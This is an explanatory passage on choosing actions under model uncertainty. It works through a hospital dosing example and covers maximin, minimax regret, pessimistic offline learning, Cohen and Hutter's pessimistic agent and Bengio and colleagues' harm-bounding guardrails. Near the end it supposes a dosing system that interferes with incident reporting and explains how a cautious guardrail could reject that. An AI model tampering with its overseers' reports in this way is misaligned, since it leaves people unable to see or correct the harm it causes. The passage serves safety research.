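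Suppose the hospital is unsure only about harm, and knows that 5 mg would cure 10 percent of these patients, 6 mg 20 percent, 7 mg 44 percent and 8 mg 65 percent. Under both models, the probability of serious harm is 0.08 at 5 mg and 0.10 at 6 mg. At 7 mg it is 0.35 under A and 0.115 under B, and at 8 mg it is 0.6 under A and 0.13 under B. The hospital scores each dose by the share of patients cured minus the share seriously harmed. This gives an interval for each untested dose, from 0.09 to 0.325 for 7 mg and from 0.05 to 0.52 for 8 mg.

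| Dose | Value if A is true | Value if B is true | Worst value | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 6 mg | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 7 mg | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 0.114 |
| 8 mg | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.097 |

Regret here is measured against the best dose under the same model, and the last column uses the prior of 0.9 on A.

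One dose dominates another if it is at least as good under every model and better under at least one. Here 6 mg dominates 5 mg, so the hospital can discard 5 mg. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this step, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining actions.

The maximin rule picks the dose with the highest worst value, which is 6 mg. Minimax regret picks the dose with the smallest maximum regret. This is 8 mg, because staying at 6 mg loses 0.42 per patient if B is true, while giving 8 mg loses only 0.05 if A is true. Maximising expected value under the prior gives 7 mg.

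The result depends on how heavily the hospital weighs injuries against cures. Its score counts one injury as equal to one cure, so 8 mg looks only slightly bad under model A, even though it injures 60 percent of patients. If an injury counts as much as two cures, the hospital would choose 7 mg under minimax regret and 6 mg under the other two rules. If an injury counts as much as 16 cures, 8 mg is worse than 6 mg under both models, so the hospital can discard it without applying a further rule.

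Each rule counts only the value of the present choice and leaves out what the hospital would learn from a dose. If B is true and the hospital stays at 6 mg, it keeps losing 0.42 per patient.

### Splitting the patients between doses

Minimax regret can give a different answer when the hospital doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Manski considers a health planner who can divide patients between a tested treatment worth v and an untested one worth somewhere between l and u, where v lies between the two. The largest regret is smallest if the share who get the untested treatment is

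(u − v) / (u − l)

In one of his examples, a trial has compared a high dose with no drug but has not tested a middle dose. The high dose is worth 0.65, and the middle dose could be worth anywhere from 0.27 to 0.81. A doctor with a single patient would choose the high dose, for which the largest possible regret is 0.167. A planner with many patients can reduce this to 0.116 by giving 31 percent of them the middle dose. A planner using maximin would give nobody the middle dose.

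A hospital choosing only between 6 and 8 mg would give 8 mg to 89 percent (0.42/0.47) of its patients. Even if an injury counted as much as ten cures, about 3 percent would still get 8 mg. Splitting patients this way would correct the hospital's belief because it creates the overlap that the records lack. But, as with Li and colleagues' algorithm, a good average result doesn't protect the patients who receive 8 mg.

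Evidence from elsewhere may not settle which action to take. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a choice between a new policy and the status quo when even unlimited data might not show which is better. It proves that if the estimates have normally distributed errors, no decision rule dominates any other. Even a rule that adopts the policy only when the evidence looks bad is not dominated, because the same data can come from a world where the policy helps or from one where it harms. Adopting the policy more often is better in the first world and worse in the second.

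Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that maximin generally keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Minimax regret does use the data, but if the uncertainty is large enough, infinitely many rules are equally good by its standard. Suppose a trial elsewhere has a standard error of 3 points, and the true effect here could differ from the effect there by up to 10 points. If the trial finds no effect, two of these rules give the new treatment to half the patients. If it finds a benefit of 10 points, one rule gives the treatment to practically everyone and the other to 91 percent. They favour the rule that splits patients least often.

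Manski prefers minimax regret because people disagree about priors and the choice of prior can decide the outcome. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) also recommends minimax regret when a prior is hard to specify. These are good reasons not to use expected value, but weaker reasons to reject maximin when a mistake is permanent. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) concludes that a decision can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion, so the hospital should state which one it used.

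### Why learners overvalue what they have rarely seen

A program that learns a policy from records may compare thousands of policies, which biases it towards those with the least data. Suppose a standard treatment has cured 60 percent of 1,000 recorded patients, and 20 unusual treatments have each been tried on ten patients. Each unusual treatment really cures half of patients, but has about a 17 percent chance of curing at least 70 percent of the ten it was tried on. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 98 percent, so a program that picks the treatment with the best record will almost certainly pick one that is worse than the standard treatment.

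If an action never appears in the records, the program has to rely on a fitted model's guess. Some guesses will be too high, and a program that picks the highest guess tends to pick one of these. The error can also spread when a treatment has several steps. The deep Q-networks described earlier estimate an action's value from the highest estimate in the next situation. If that estimate is for an action nobody has tried, its error passes back to every earlier step that leads there.

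An agent that could act would try the overrated action and get worse results than it predicted. An agent learning offline, from a fixed set of records, can't do this. Its false belief that an action is safe therefore lasts as long as a false belief that an action is dangerous, until the hospital adopts the policy and patients are injured.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use the term "spurious correlation" for this problem, in which an action with little data looks good by chance and misleads the learner. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated value, whereas many exploring agents add a bonus of the same form to make themselves try uncertain actions. Jin and colleagues prove that the remaining loss depends on how well the data cover the situations and actions that the best policy would lead to, and not on how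 well they cover other policies.

### The penalised objective

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply the same principle to choosing one action for each person. Let Q(π) be the true value of policy π and Q̂(π) its estimate from weighted records. The learner picks the policy that maximises

Q̂(π) − R(π)

where R(π) is large enough that, with high probability, |Q̂(π) − Q(π)| ≤ R(π) for every policy at once. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the one the learner picks, then

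Q(π*) − Q(π̂) ≤ 2R(π*)

The true value of π̂ is at least its penalised estimate, which is at least the penalised estimate of π* because the learner chose π̂ for having the highest one. The penalised estimate of π* is at most 2R(π*) below its true value, so the true value of π̂ is at most 2R(π*) below that of π*.

Suppose the best policy is worth 0.70, and the learner estimates its value at 0.69 with a penalty of 0.02. A bad policy is worth 0.40, but the learner estimates 0.75 because it has few relevant records, so the penalty is 0.40. Without penalties, the learner picks the bad policy. Subtracting the penalties gives 0.67 for the best policy and 0.35 for the bad one, so the learner picks the best. The guarantee limits its loss to 0.04, however poor its estimates of other policies are. Without penalties, the learner would need accurate estimates of every policy it considers.

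A policy's penalty is larger when the logging policy was less likely to take its actions. If the logging policy gave every action of the best policy a probability of at least C, the loss after T records is at most of order 1/√(CT), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on how varied the policies are. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The guarantee also applies to comparisons with other policies, so if the records cover the best policy poorly but a nearly equal one well, the learner does almost as well as the nearly equal one.

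The constants in this guarantee are large. Suppose the hospital chooses between two doses by a cutoff in kidney function, and C is 0.1. With 10,000 records, the limit on the loss that holds with 95 percent probability is about 3.6, although no loss can exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 takes about 20 million records. In practice, Jin and colleagues set the size of the penalty by cross-validation, trying several sizes and testing the resulting policies on records left out of the training. They report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets. Their method also needs the exact probabilities with which the logging policy chose each action, which a website's software can record but doctors usually can't provide.

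Jin and colleagues set Q̂ to minus infinity for any policy that would give a recorded patient a dose she had no chance of receiving, so the first hospital's learner would never choose 8 mg. This is a sensible way to decide, but the score doesn't predict what the dose would do. A harmless vitamin would get the same score if no patient in the records could have received it. If B is true and 8 mg is the best dose, the guarantee is only that the hospital will do about as well as the best well-covered policy.

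### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter apply pessimism to an agent that keeps acting and learning. The agent considers only its most probable world-models, taking just enough of them for their combined posterior probability to exceed a threshold β. It then applies maximin to these models, finding each policy's lowest expected reward under any of them and following the policy for which that reward is highest.

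With odds of 9 to 1 on A, the agent stays at 6 mg for any β. If the odds were 9 to 1 on B instead, an agent with a β of 0.85 would consider only B and give 8 mg, while one with a β of 0.95 would also have to consider A and would give 6 mg. β therefore determines how improbable a danger can be and still affect what the agent does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as a program within set limits of time and memory could recognise it. The proof compares the true world with a hypothetical one that is identical until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, the agent's observations are equally probable in both worlds, so the ratio of the two worlds' posterior probabilities stays fixed.

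The true world's posterior probability also has at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to a hundredth of its prior value. So if β is close enough to 1, the twin probably always remains among the models the agent considers. While it does, any policy that would cause the event at once has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent leaves the decision to a mentor.

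The argument works like the proof of the Try Everything lemma, except that the untried dose now has a bad outcome in the imagined copy of the world instead of a good one. In both cases the agent has no evidence for or against the copy, so being pessimistic about 8 mg doesn't mean the agent knows what 8 mg does.

The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If this prior is 0.01, β must be at least 0.9995 to guarantee a chance of at most 5 percent. If the prior is one in a billion, β must be within 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world's probability rises before the agent takes over. The twin's probability rises in the same proportion, so if it started far below the true world's, it stays far below.

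The theorem also applies only to unprecedented events. One in ten of the hospital's patients at 6 mg has already suffered serious harm, so the theorem doesn't cover serious harm in general. It could still cover the first 8 mg dose, or the first death if nobody has died.

### What pessimism costs

The same proof applies to harmless events. Prescribing a blue tablet for the first time also has a twin world, one in which blue tablets end all reward. If a program can recognise the event and the agent gives this twin at least as much prior probability as the twin for a catastrophe, any β that guards against the catastrophe also discourages prescribing the blue tablet. Cohen and Hutter conclude more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably see no use in causing anything unprecedented.

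A mentor keeps this from paralysing the agent. In each round, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor's policy from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Once the mentor has prescribed a blue tablet, prescribing another is no longer unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

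It can also do better than the mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever β is. But the probability that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

The agent also needs a lot of computation, because it has to update the probabilities of a vast set of world-models and find the worst case among the leading ones for every policy. Cohen and Hutter say this is feasible only for very simple sets of models, and hope that approximations will preserve some of the safety. An approximation could easily lose that safety, because the proof relies on one improbable twin among a great many models.

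### Bounding the harm from a proposed action

Someone who already has an agent may only want to check the actions it proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm, so that a guardrail can reject the action if that limit is too high. They compare this to asking a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The committee's average estimate of the danger may be wrong, but the most worried member's estimate can't be lower than that of the member who is correct.

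The simplest result concerns independent observations. The learner multiplies each world-model's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the model with the highest product. After enough data, the probability of harm predicted by this model is at least the true one. The proof relies on the posterior settling on the true model, which requires that no two models give the same probabilities to all possible data.

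Models A and B break this condition because they give the same probability to every record of doses up to 6 mg. With a prior of 0.9 on A, the products for 8 mg are 0.54 for A and 0.013 for B, so the method selects A and gives a limit of 0.6, which is valid whichever model is true. With a prior of 0.9 on B, the products are 0.06 for A and 0.117 for B, so the method selects B and gives a limit of 0.13. If A is true, that limit is too low, since the real probability is 0.6, and no number of low-dose records would correct it. The result therefore doesn't cover models that differ only on untried actions.

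A second result allows observations to depend on earlier ones and doesn't require the models to differ in this way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time:

P(harm | true model) ≤ maxᵢ [P(i | D) × P(harm | i)] / [δ × P(true model)]

Here P(i | D) is the posterior probability of model i, and P(true model) is the prior probability of the true one. If δ is 0.05 and that prior is 0.1, the hospital divides by 0.005, which is the same as multiplying by 200. The limit for 8 mg is then 0.54/0.005 = 108. Even for 6 mg, where both models give a harm rate of 0.10, the limit is 0.09/0.005 = 18. No probability can exceed 1, so neither limit rules anything out. For the limit to fall below 0.15, every model's product would have to be below 0.00075.

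Bengio and colleagues also prove a much tighter version. The hospital ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, the true model stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm predicted by any kept model is then a valid limit. With α just below 0.005, the hospital keeps both A and B, and the limits are 0.6 for 8 mg and 0.10 for 6 mg. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.15 would allow 6 mg and reject 8 mg, whichever model is true.

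### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a game with ten possible actions. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn a reward. Each reward also includes random noise. The agent seeks high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail, with at most 25 rounds per game.

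With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the tighter bound rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as a simpler one that used the average prediction of all the models, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

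There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with the same prior probability, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test, the limits calculated with large values of α still overestimated the harm more often than the theorem promised. That good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where a mistake matters less. For actions that really had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the limits were usually too low.

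A guardrail that used the true probabilities also failed to keep the agent alive when it allowed risks of up to 10 percent. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has a 93 percent chance of dying. A hospital that limits the risk of each dose therefore also has to consider how many doses it will give.

The game was easier than the hospital's problem in one respect. The game's actions shared features, so the learner could find out something about a dangerous action by trying a safe one.

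### Cautious models that the data never refute

Some models make different predictions only when the data is inaccurate. Suppose the hospital learns about injuries from incident forms. One model predicts injuries, and another predicts what staff will write on the forms. While the forms are accurate, both models fit the records equally well. If the dosing system prevented staff from filling in forms, the second model would predict less harm and the first would not. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the hospital will probably keep both models until the reporting first fails. If the first model classifies interference with the forms as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to interfere.

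The same caution can block a useful action forever. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. They do not settle how to limit the resulting loss, but suggest having a mentor demonstrate that such actions are safe. If B is true, model A is such a model, and it keeps the limit for 8 mg at 0.6.

Complete results from a hospital with comparable patients could change this. Ten harmless 8 mg doses in a row would reduce A's posterior to about 0.4 percent. The guardrail would then drop A, and the limit for 8 mg would fall to 0.13. If A were true, the chance of ten harmless doses in a row would be about one in 10,000.
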